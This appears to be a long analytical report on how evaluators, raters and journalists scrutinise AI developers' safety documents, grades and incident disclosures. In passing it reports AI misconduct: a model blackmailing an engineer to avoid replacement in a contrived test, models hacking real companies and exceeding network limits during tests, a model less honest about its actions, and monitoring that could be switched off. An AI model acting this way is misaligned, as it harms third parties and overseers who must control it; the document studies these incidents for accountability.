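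Despite all this, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It relied on evidence from outside the report, including its own tests and months of use of Opus 4.6 without credible reports that it had automated a whole field of research. METR (2026) had taken a similar view of the sabotage report in March. It worried that the model might behave better when it recognised a test, and noted some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, but was reassured by several weeks of public use without major incidents. This reasoning is sensible for a model already in use, but it would not help anyone decide whether to release one, because evidence from public use is only available after release.

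Mowshowitz's objections to the August report were more about its logic. Anthropic listed eight ways in which a misaligned model could contribute to catastrophe, from planting weaknesses in code to undermining government decisions, and argued that each was unlikely or that the company could limit the harm. Mowshowitz replied that preparing for eight chosen scenarios gives little assurance about a ninth. Anthropic also argued that its monitoring would probably catch serious misbehaviour. He pointed out that the company's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during testing, and hacked real websites in three incidents, before a review prompted by events at OpenAI uncovered this. He finished the section slightly less confident that the risk was low, because he had expected stronger arguments.

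### Missing results

On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that spends longer on hard problems. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's safety framework requires it to run new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The Midas Project asked whether Google had published any such evaluations.

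Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that a Google spokesperson first replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When The Midas Project followed up, Google added that it had "conducted additional safety evaluations" confirming that the model was safe to launch. A week after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher took this as a sign that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. If so, users had a frontier model for seven days before Google published any results for it.

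This inference is plausible, but Google did not confirm it. Whether Google broke a promise also depends on what it had promised. If it ran the extra evaluations before launch, it may have kept its commitment to evaluate but not told anyone the results. Gallagher does not describe any correction of the first answer. Outsiders could read the card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but Google may well have planned to publish it that week anyway.

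The Midas Project noticed the gap quickly and without inside access because it needed only a benchmark score and a sentence from Google's framework. It could not establish which model users had been talking to, which only Google could have confirmed.

### Changed thresholds

Readers can also check whether a developer has changed its threshold for calling a model dangerous. Mowshowitz found that Anthropic had narrowed its threshold for novel biological weapons to cover only models that could substitute for scarce human expertise. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the earlier test was whether a model could "significantly help".

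The difference matters for Mythos 5, which Anthropic placed below the threshold in June while conceding that it could probably help expert teams. Under the old wording, the model might have crossed the threshold. Anthropic may have had good reasons for the change, since almost any capable model helps an expert somewhat and a threshold that every model crosses is useless. Mowshowitz accepted substitution as a reasonable main scenario to worry about, but didn't want Anthropic to ignore the others. He also wanted companies to honour a threshold even if they now think it is mistaken, because they are most likely to find reasons to relax it when a release is waiting.

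xAI left its threshold alone and argued that it did not apply. In August 2025 the company published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test of honesty called MASK. Gallagher reports that it released Grok Code Fast 1 a week later with a score of 71.9%. xAI said the model was meant for coding, so the rule didn't cover it. Gallagher argues that dishonesty may be more dangerous in a coding model, which can act on a computer with less supervision. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a rate of 49%, just inside the limit. That could mean that the rule had some effect, or that xAI stopped working on the problem once it had met the target.

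### Safeguards that are missing or undescribed

In the introduction to its February 2026 safety report on GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI wrote that it was "activating associated safeguards" for a model with high cyber capability. On page 29, but not in the introduction, it acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the standard in its own framework. OpenAI said that the framework was ambiguous, and that it required safeguards against misalignment only if the model could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI had no robust way to test for that ability. The Midas Project's complaint, mentioned earlier, was about this problem.

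In June 2026 the software developer and blogger Simon Willison quoted an apology from Anthropic for using "invisible safeguards". The company explained that visible safeguards take time to make robust because people can probe them, while it could target invisible ones more narrowly and ship them quickly. It called that choice "the wrong tradeoff" and said users should be able to see what safeguards exist and why.

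Anthropic has a better case for secrecy about how it monitors its AI agents. It admitted in its August report that the monitoring missed some of the agents' work and could be switched off in simple ways. It redacted those methods from the public version to keep them out of search indexes and future training data. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity commentary written a day after the report's publication, called the redaction reasonable but a notable gap in transparency. A METR staff member had spent three weeks attacking the monitoring system and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic had fixed.

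Anthropic also disclosed in August that, from May 2025 to April 2026, its filters against biological weapons had not run on any traffic from its human feedback platforms. The Next Web reported that about 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. Researchers would be unlikely to find a fault like this by comparing published documents, because finding it requires either an inspection inside the company or a disclosure by the company.

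### Few readers, mostly from one community

METR, Mowshowitz and Stein-Perlman all belong to the community that formed around the fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and they cite one another. The Midas Project cited Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, to support its reading of OpenAI's framework. Agreement among readers who share sources is weaker evidence than agreement among people with no connection to each other. Their shared concerns also influence what they look for, and they have written much more about loss of control and biological weapons than about privacy or discrimination.

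But people who don't share those concerns can check most of their findings. A sceptic can see that "less than 50%" covers a wide range, or compare a test score with the threshold in xAI's policy. The readers also reach different conclusions. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from a misaligned Opus 4.6 was very low, while Mowshowitz was inclined to call the misalignment risk in the August report "medium", although that report covered newer and more capable models. Zhu and the cybersecurity commentator had other interests in the documents.

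The small number of readers is a more serious problem than their shared outlook. Mowshowitz and Stein-Perlman each worked alone, so an illness or a new job could end either one's criticism. Expertise is also limited. METR did not review the February report's two sections on chemical and biological weapons, and said that it lacked expertise in fields such as biological weapons and cybersecurity. A company can truthfully say that METR reviewed its risk report, but METR's approval of one section does not extend to the others.

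### Dependence on developers

METR signed a non-disclosure agreement with Anthropic, and Anthropic could request redactions to the review or veto its publication. An organisation in that position has a reason to soften its criticism, since the developer might not allow another review after a harsh one. Outsiders also cannot easily tell how common such arrangements are. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports omitted the evaluators' conflicts of interest and the access they had been given.

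METR disclosed its terms, which included some protection. Anthropic let it say publicly throughout the process that a review was under way, so people could have noticed if none appeared. METR could also have indicated any redactions, but Anthropic made none. METR published a finding that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, which a captured reviewer would be unlikely to do. It also wants future agreements to drop the general veto. Outsiders can't see whether any criticism became milder during the weeks of discussion before publication.

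Money seems to be less of a problem. METR's description of the process mentions no payment from Anthropic, and Mowshowitz needs nobody's permission to read a public document. He does depend on a developer in a smaller way, since he uses Anthropic's Claude Opus to help edit his posts. In his commentary on the August report, he at first found METR's test of the monitoring system reassuring, because none of the new weaknesses was as severe as those Anthropic already knew about. When Claude pointed out that this was not so reassuring, he agreed and became more critical of Anthropic.

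The dependence on access is harder to avoid, because the developer decides whether a review happens and which parts it covers. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, had the authority to request an outside review of the August report, but Mowshowitz noted that it had not done so.

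## Do published grades change what developers do?

Most people who want to know how a developer handles safety will never read a 200-page system card, but they may look at a grade. Three organisations have repeatedly turned developers' documents into scores. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, grades whole companies. SaferAI, a French non-profit, scores safety frameworks. Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) scores how much companies disclose. Developers respond to these raters, mostly by answering their questions, but there is much less evidence that they have changed their safety policies to earn a better grade.

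### How the AI Safety Index produces a grade

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) covers nine companies. The institute's staff chose 37 indicators, such as whether a company pays outsiders to find flaws in its models. They grouped these into six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing.

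The staff then collected evidence up to 3 June from system cards, frameworks, research papers, benchmark results and news reports. They also sent each company a 35-question survey on matters companies rarely publish, such as whistleblowing procedures. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered it.

Seven outside reviewers graded the companies. Five are professors who work on AI, one is a governance scholar, and one runs a youth organisation that campaigns for AI regulation. Each gave letter grades in the domains they knew best, against fixed standards rather than on a curve, and decided how much weight to give each indicator. An A is worth 4.0, a B 3.0 and an F zero, with about 0.3 added for a plus or subtracted for a minus. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain scores. It keeps individual grades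 confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much the reviewers disagreed.

The reviewers worked from about 85 pages of grading sheets in which the staff had summarised the evidence on all nine companies, so they did not need to read the companies' documents. The staff are therefore the main readers of those documents, and a fact they missed would probably not affect the grade.

The table compares the scores with those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), the Winter 2025 edition, published in December.

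| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) | -0.01 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) | -0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) | -0.07 |
| Meta | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) | +0.22 |
| Z.ai | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) | -0.24 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) | -0.11 |
| xAI | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) | -0.52 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) | -0.55 |
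| Mistral | not graded | 0.33 (F) | n/a |

Seven of the eight companies graded in both editions scored lower the second time, but the changes for the top three are too small to mean much. When all seven reviewers grade a domain and one of them lowers a grade by one notch, such as from B to B-, the overall score drops by about 0.007. Anthropic's drop equals one or two such changes. OpenAI went from C+ to C because its score fell just below the 2.3 boundary between those grades, and the text of the summer report still calls its grade a C+.

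The panel also lost two of its eight winter reviewers, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Jessica Newman, and gained Robert Trager. The institute added two indicators to the current-harms domain, one on how companies respond to serious incidents and one on military use of their models. These changes could easily account for a shift of a few hundredths of a point, but they are a less convincing explanation for the half-point falls at xAI and DeepSeek.

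### Scoring promises and scoring disclosure

In a 2025 paper for SaferAI, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria include whether the company defines the maximum risk it will accept and whether it has an executive in charge of risk.

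A framework gets 0% on a criterion it does not mention and 100% if it meets the highest standard. Firm wording such as "we will" scores higher than discretionary wording such as "we may consider". Two researchers did the initial scoring and two more checked it. The team published its reasons for all 780 scores, with quotations from the frameworks, so individual scores are much easier to challenge than those in the AI Safety Index.

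Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. They calculated that a company would score 54% if it copied the best existing answer to every criterion, so companies could improve a great deal without inventing anything.

SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third in the ranking with 24%. Stelling and colleagues disclose this, but it is still awkward for a rater to have helped a company it rates. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, which the company has since replaced.

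SaferAI's earlier ratings, which Semafor covered in *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (July 2025), also used 65 criteria. Its first ratings, in 2024, counted system cards and research papers as well. SaferAI later stopped counting them, partly because they could favour large companies that publish a lot.

The Stanford team's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on 100 indicators of disclosure. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025 (Wan, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). However, the team had made several indicators stricter (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). It had also added four companies, including xAI and DeepSeek, to a list that now has 13. The two averages therefore cannot show how much the same companies' openness changed.

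Wan found that companies usually disclose the results of capability and risk tests, but say less about their methods and how third parties were involved. They also do poorly on reproducibility, which fits Chaudhury's finding that outsiders could directly verify only about a fifth of the claims in developers' documents.

### Why raters disagree

A grade can measure what a company discloses, what it promises or what it does. Stanford's index measures disclosure, and SaferAI's ratings measure promises. The AI Safety Index combines all three by averaging grades for written frameworks and information sharing with grades for benchmark performance and real incidents. The Future of Life Institute, which publishes the index, acknowledges it cannot independently verify companies' claims and has to assume official reports are truthful. It also says poor transparency is hard to tell apart from poor safety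 practice.

The difference between promises and conduct is clearest for xAI. SaferAI gave it 75% for its commitment to disclose risk assessments, one of the highest scores on that criterion. But Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, even though it had committed to share evaluation results. SaferAI also gave xAI 50% for its leadership's stated commitment to safety, but the AI Safety Index reports no evidence that the company has a meaningful safety team.

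The raters also rank Meta and Google DeepMind differently. SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The Future of Life Institute also placed Google DeepMind well ahead in both editions. Stelling and colleagues explain that they scored only the frameworks, whereas the others also considered factors such as safety research and model cards. Meta's framework describes more precisely how a model could lead to catastrophe and how the company would monitor it after release. Google DeepMind's framework relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

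That explains much of the disagreement, but not all of it. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence to grade safety frameworks, yet its reviewers gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-. They credited Google DeepMind's approach to security levels and criticised Meta's treatment of chemical and biological risks. The reviewers could weight the indicators as they liked, and they had more recent evidence. SaferAI's one-point gap was also too small to support a ranking. Because the two raters share material, their agreement that Anthropic and OpenAI have the best frameworks is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent studies would be.

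### What developers did after receiving a grade

The ratings most clearly affect whether companies answer the raters' questions. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute advised Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud to complete its survey. Meta did so for the next edition, but the other two did not. xAI had answered the winter survey and then stopped, so the number of companies answering stayed at five. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, also submitted reports for Stanford CRFM's index, according to *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). The Stanford team had to write the reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI.

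The summer index reports OpenAI's statement that external testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". This probably came from OpenAI's survey answers, since the survey covers both external testing and internal use. California keeps developers' filings on internal use confidential, so a voluntary survey may be one of the few ways for outsiders to learn about internal use before external testing is complete.

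However, answering the survey can raise a company's grade. Participation is one of the ten indicators for information sharing, and the answers also provide evidence for other indicators. For example, 16 of the survey questions concern whistleblowing, as do three of the four governance indicators. Meta's biggest gain was in information sharing, from D- to D+. xAI's letter grades fell furthest in information sharing, from C to D, and governance, from D to F. Meta's rise and xAI's fall may therefore partly reflect how much they cooperated with the institute rather than a change in how safely they build models.

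Meta also made more substantial improvements, publishing a more detailed framework and running more evaluations. But it had several reasons to improve other than its grade. The reviewers linked its change of attitude to a leadership reshuffle, and the institute notes that several companies updated their frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. For xAI, reviewers mentioned the lack of data on whether its models could automate AI research, and the absence of anyone with clear authority to act when a model crosses a threshold.

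The institute advises each company, so one way to test its influence is to check whether the companies had followed its winter advice by the summer.

| Advice in Winter 2025 | Position in Summer 2026 |
|---|---|
| Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud should complete the survey | Only Meta completed it |
| Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud should publish a safety framework | None of them had one |
| Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind should make their thresholds measurable | The institute repeated the advice to all three |
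| OpenAI and Google DeepMind should lobby less against state AI safety laws | The institute still found both companies comparatively hostile to safety regulation |
| xAI should cover more risks and say what it will do when a model crosses a threshold | The institute repeated the advice |

The survey is the only clear success, and it is also the easiest item on the list. But seven months is a short time to redesign a safety framework, and a company could be working on unpublished changes.

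Anthropic's whistleblower policy is a more promising example. By the winter edition, the company had given the institute details of the policy and promised to publish a version soon, and by the summer it had done so. The survey may have prompted that promise, but California's new law also protects whistleblowers, which would have given the company another reason to publish. In its accounts of companies' progress, the institute attributes no policy change to its grades and quotes no developer who does.

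Google DeepMind has not taken some fairly cheap steps that could improve its scores. SaferAI gave it 0% for having an executive risk officer and 10% for internal audit, and the summer index was still recommending a risk officer and an independent audit. Both would cost a company of Google's size very little compared with developing a reliable test for whether a model is deceptive.

xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were working on their study, and the revisions lost them points on several criteria. Google DeepMind replaced the names of three oversight councils with the phrase "appropriate governance function". xAI dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. SaferAI had been publishing ratings since October 2024, so both companies had reason to expect someone would score the new versions.

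Stelling and colleagues write that research suggests companies often respond to public evaluation, especially when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. None of the four works they cite is about AI developers. Two are about how a company's social record attracts employees, and one is about naming and shaming corporate offenders. The fourth is a study of contraceptive knowledge among Nigerian school pupils, which is presumably a citation error. The idea is plausible, since AI companies compete hard for researchers who may care about safety. But it needs evidence from AI companies, such as cases of job candidates turning down a company because of its grade.

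### Four weakened pledges

The summer index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Some now take competitors' behaviour into account. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, said in a statement published by the Future of Life Institute that companies had "backed away from earlier commitments" to release systems only with appropriate safety measures.

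These four companies have the four highest grades in the index. The ratings may have kept them from weakening their pledges further, but nobody can observe what they would have done without the ratings.

Their grades did not consistently fall either. Anthropic gave up its unconditional pledge between the two editions, and one reviewer wrote that its retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Yet Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B-. Meta's rose from D+ to C-, OpenAI's stayed at C+, and only Google DeepMind's fell, from C+ to C. The changes in the panel may have contributed, and reviewers also praised Anthropic's framework for its detail and its provisions for outside review. Some of the pledges may not have changed between these two editions. Still, a company that watched only its grade would have learned that it could drop a central promise and get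 a higher grade. A pause pledge is one part of a long framework, and a reviewer who averages across the whole document will tend to give it little weight.

### Objections to the grades

The Future of Life Institute's first AI Safety Index, in 2024, gave Anthropic a C, Meta an F, and the other four companies a D+ or lower. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said the index's purpose was "not to shame anybody", according to an IEEE Spectrum article reposted as *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. Even if that is his intention, a public F affects a company mainly by embarrassing it.

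Developers have made arguments that conflict with the raters' standards, though not always in direct reply to a grade. Karnofsky complained that firm commitments in Anthropic's old policy put pressure on staff to declare models safe, which is an argument against giving extra points for firm wording. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has argued that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its rivals carry on with weaker safeguards. Stelling and colleagues accept that flexibility can help a company learn, especially in such a new field, but reply that outsiders cannot hold a company to a promise it may reinterpret later. They also point out that if every company measures itself against its rivals, standards can fall across the industry without anyone breaking a rule.

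Cohere left the risk of AI systems acting autonomously out of its framework, saying that research on such risks was immature. SaferAI gave Cohere 10% for justifying its exclusions. Many researchers would disagree with Cohere's judgment, but the score seems harsh if the criterion is about explaining the decision rather than getting it right.

A company might also object that it does more for safety than it publishes. Stelling and colleagues concede that such a company could score lower than one with weaker practices but better documentation. They argue that companies should still document the practices being scored, even if detailed commitments expose them to legal claims, because the frameworks are meant to hold companies accountable.

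One of the AI Safety Index's 37 indicators records whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. A company could run excellent tests and still disagree with that policy. This indicator can't have much effect on the overall grade, but it makes it easier for a company to dismiss the index as advocacy.

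Ratings could also encourage companies to make promises they do not intend to keep. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that public assessment may lead companies to make strong commitments mainly to improve their reputations. California's penalties for breaking a published framework create the opposite incentive, so a company's lawyers may well prefer weaker wording, such as "we may consider", even if it slightly lowers the company's score.

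## What do journalists take from the documents?

News stories reach far more people than system cards do, but a story usually reports only one finding from a long document. Some stories start with a striking test result, a missing document, or a watchdog's claim that a company broke a promise. Others, including many of the major safety stories of 2026, began with a company's account of something that had gone wrong. Coverage has led developers to release facts they had left out, but there is much less evidence that it has changed how they test or safeguard their models.

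### One passage in a 120-page card

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with a 120-page system card, which Willison said was nearly three times as long as the card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On page 27, Anthropic reported a test in which the model acted as an assistant at a fictional company. The model read emails implying that the company would soon replace it with another AI system and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. Anthropic also instructed the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

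The model threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of runs even when the emails stated that its replacement shared its values, and more often when they implied that the replacement did not.

Anthropic said it had built the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept being replaced. When the model had other options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. Anthropic called such extreme actions "rare and difficult to elicit", though more common than in earlier models. It did not think its concerns about the model amounted to a major new risk. The 84% blackmail rate is compatible with the description "rare" because blackmail became common only after Anthropic had constructed an unusual situation.

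The headlines did not mention that Anthropic had invented the engineer and the affair in the blackmail scenario. The BBC ran *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed*, and Fox Business ran the nearly identical *AI system resorts to blackmail when its developers try to replace it*. PC Gamer's headline used the 84% figure, and The Decoder's was about Claude blackmailing an engineer after learning it might be replaced. The least accurate was Shibu's (2025) *New AI Model Will Likely Blackmail You*, because Anthropic had seen no sign of the behaviour in ordinary use.

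The articles were better. The BBC quoted the "rare and difficult" line, explained the forced choice and reported Anthropic's conclusion about the overall risk. Nolan (2025) called the test "highly contrived" in *Anthropic’s new AI model threatened to reveal engineer’s affair*. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) led with the deception, but explained that Anthropic had put the model on a stricter safety level largely because of nuclear and biological weapons. At a company conference, Axios also asked Anthropic's executives about the behaviour. Jan Leike, who led the company's safety work, said that the behaviour justified thorough testing but that the released model had ended up "in a really good spot".

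Reporters also drew on other parts of the card. Nolan and Axios wrote that Apollo Research, an outside testing group, had advised against releasing an early version of the model. Nolan added that early versions would help plan terrorist attacks, and that Anthropic had largely fixed this by restoring a dataset it had accidentally left out of training.

The blackmail passage takes up about 1,400 of the card's 245,000 characters, or 0.6%. Seven pages earlier, Anthropic reported that the model, with safeguards on, scored 89% for preventing prompt injection attacks, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as a web page or an email. That score suggests that about one attack in nine got through. A customer who lets the model operate a computer is much more likely to encounter prompt injection than blackmail, but none of the three articles by the BBC, Nolan and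 Axios mentioned it.

Reporters seem to prefer findings that resemble human misconduct or come with a clear verdict from an outsider. They give less attention to tables of scores and the reasoning behind a safety level. This pattern is based on a few articles about one document, and no study yet seems to have measured it across many documents.

### A card that came late

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 without a model card. A reporter needs no technical knowledge to notice a missing document and ask the company about it. Google told Fortune on 2 April that more safety information was "forthcoming". The next day Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the model had no card because it was an "experimental" release. TIME later pointed out that Google had already offered the model to all its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions.

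In *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, published on 9 April, Nolan and Kahn (2025) set out the promises that Google appeared to have broken. At the White House in 2023, Google had pledged to publish a report with every major release more powerful than the best existing models, and it had made a similar pledge under a G7 code of conduct. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, it had promised to explain how outsiders, including governments, helped assess its models' risks. Google did not answer Fortune's questions about whether the British or American government institutes had tested the new model.

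Google published a model card on 16 April, 22 days after releasing the model. Fortune counted six pages and TIME counted eight. Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called the card "meager". According to Fortune, Google called any suggestion that it had reneged on its commitments "inaccurate". On 28 April the company added a 17-page document with results from specific tests, which mentioned "third-party external testers" but did not name them.

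Google published the first card a week after Nolan and Kahn's article, so the coverage may have led Google to publish it sooner. But Google had promised the information before the article ran, and it may have planned from the start to publish the card when it launched a "preview" version of the model, which it did the same day.

### From news story to parliamentary letter

*Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, by the activist group PauseAI, compares Google's conduct with two of the promises made in Seoul and takes much of its evidence from the press. It cites Doshi's interview with TechCrunch, and it treats Google's failure to answer Fortune as proof that the company broke its promise to explain the role of governments.

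PauseAI had a weaker argument about Google's other promise, to assess risks before deploying a model, because Google said it had done so. PauseAI therefore accused Google only of violating the "spirit" of that commitment by publishing so late and not mentioning outside testers.

PauseAI's British members then asked their MPs to sign an open letter, and the group gave TIME the text in advance. Sixty parliamentarians signed, including Des Browne, a former defence secretary. In the letter, released on 29 August 2025, they called Google's delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". Nolan (2025) reports in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* that they wanted Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish safety evaluations on a set timetable, and name its outside testers, with the dates of each test.

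Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that its models underwent "rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI", the British government's AI Security Institute. It told TIME that Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis had also tested the models, and that the British institute got access only after the release on 25 March. PauseAI had found none of these details in the reports Google published up to June. Tests that begin after a release can't inform the decision to release. The Seoul commitments required companies to explain what role governments had, though they did not strictly require a government to test a model before its release.

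About five months after the release, Google disclosed new information when a magazine asked about a letter from 60 parliamentarians. There is no sign that it accepted the letter's demands. The Deep Think update that Gallagher described came out in February 2026 without published safety results of its own. A fixed timetable would have prevented this kind of gap.

The focus on Google was partly due to location, since Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Joseph Miller, who directs PauseAI's British branch, told TIME that the group had concerns about other companies too but had focused on Google because it was close by. TIME noted that xAI had at that point published no safety report for Grok 4. That is arguably a worse lapse, but no parliamentary letter followed. Other watchdogs also take their concerns to the press. Fortune, for example, reported The Midas Project's complaint about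 GPT-5.3-Codex.

### Where the stories of 2026 began

The table sorts thirteen safety stories from 2026 by how they became public. The selection is illustrative rather than random, and it leans heavily towards July to September, when companies disclosed a series of intrusions by their own models.

| Story | Public in | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its unconditional pledge to pause | February | Scheduled document: new safety framework |
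| OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex appear to fall short of its framework | February | Scheduled document: safety report, read by a watchdog |
| OpenAI models break into Hugging Face | July | Incident disclosure |
| Anthropic models breach three organisations during tests | July | Incident disclosure |
| A Meta model gets into an outside organisation during a test | By September | Incident disclosure |
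| Anthropic's bioweapons filters had not covered contractors' chats | August | Scheduled document: risk report |
| GPT-6 Astra reaches OpenAI's "Critical" level for cyberattacks | September | Scheduled document: assessment for the launch |
| Anthropic reports a fourth intrusion | September | Incident disclosure |
| OpenAI publishes six cases of misaligned behaviour | September | Incident disclosure |
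| A Gemini model breaks into three companies | September | Reporter's inquiry |
| An OpenAI agent gets around network limits during training | September | Incident disclosure |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | September | Newspaper exclusive, confirmed by OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra carries out simulated supply-chain attacks | September | Tests by the UK AI Security Institute |

Ten of the thirteen stories came from developers' own publications. Only four of those ten drew on scheduled documents, the kind that the new laws mostly require, and the other six drew on incident disclosures. California keeps the incident reports it receives confidential, so reporters depend largely on what companies choose to tell the public.

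The six incident stories are not fully independent. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed incidents linked to tests by the same security firm, Irregular. OpenAI's admission also prompted Anthropic to check its records. The table might have included more system cards if there had been fewer incidents that summer.

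The Gemini story also involved Irregular, but Google did not volunteer the information. Anews' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026) summarises the original Wall Street Journal report. In May, Irregular gave Gemini a task involving a simulated company that shared its name with a real one, and left internet access open by mistake. The model guessed a password to enter one real company's service and used login details from public repositories to enter two others. Google said the model stopped each time once it identified the systems as real.

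Irregular told Google about the intrusions at the end of July. Google did not disclose them publicly until the Journal asked in September. It argued that they did not warrant disclosure because they had caused no harm, and compared them to a "bug bounty", in which companies reward people for finding security flaws. Jack Cable, who runs the AI security company Corridor, replied that the real problem was models exceeding their limits and "doing actual cyberattacks". Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* includes Google's statement that the affected companies had been notified, and Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that Google notified authorities.

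The public therefore found out last, and SB 53 probably would not have changed that. If the Journal had not asked, outsiders might never have had anything to read.

Reporters were also the main source on GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October but then shelved. A shelved model may never get a system card. On 28 September, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and on telling users what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* explains that the model could carry on with a task without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools when that was unsafe. It had also become less likely to leave a hard task unfinished, and Jain said it was difficult to balance persistence against restraint.

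The news that OpenAI had shelved its newest model may not have been a leak. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day, and Jain spoke on the record. Whether a reporter uncovered the story or OpenAI offered it, outsiders have less to check than they would with a released model. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but that the Journal's report did not name the evaluations.

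Many articles can also depend on one reporter's work. Most outlets that covered the Gemini and GPT-6.1 Astra stories retold the Journal's account, but in different words. Mint's headline was *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, while the Free Press Journal's used "scraps". Digital Trends added that OpenAI would investigate the problem and keep refining the model, so the company had cancelled the October launch but not necessarily the model.

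### What changed after the coverage

In June 2025, after the May headlines about blackmail, Anthropic published further tests covering 16 models from several developers. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Willison noted that the original passage had attracted a lot of media attention and that Anthropic now emphasised that the problem was not unique to its models. The contents page of Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025), published in August for Claude Opus 4.1, lists a section on "agentic misalignment evaluations".

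The headlines may have encouraged the testing of other companies' models for blackmail, but they probably did not start it. The BBC's article on the original card quotes Aengus Lynch, who described himself as a safety researcher at Anthropic, as saying "We see blackmail across all frontier models", so that testing had evidently already begun.

The evidence on the Gemini intrusions is clearer. Reporters informed the public about them, but the companies seem to have acted for other reasons. Google said it had worked with Irregular to change its testing process. Irregular told reporters that it had fixed all known problems on its side "weeks ago", before the Journal's story appeared. Likewise, OpenAI had already decided against releasing GPT-6.1 Astra when the public heard about it.

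### Does coverage punish candour?

A developer might see the Claude headlines and decide to publish less. Anthropic ran a difficult test on its own model and reported the result, and the May headlines were about Claude blackmailing people. Its rivals' models turned out to behave in much the same way. Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, reports that in the June study Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash both resorted to blackmail 96% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta did so 80% of the time.

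But reporters also gave Anthropic credit. In the article on the engineer's affair, Nolan noted that Anthropic had launched its models with a full safety report "unlike some other leading AI companies", and that Google and OpenAI had been criticized for late or missing cards. Google's late card drew critical stories from April to August and an accusation of a breach of trust.

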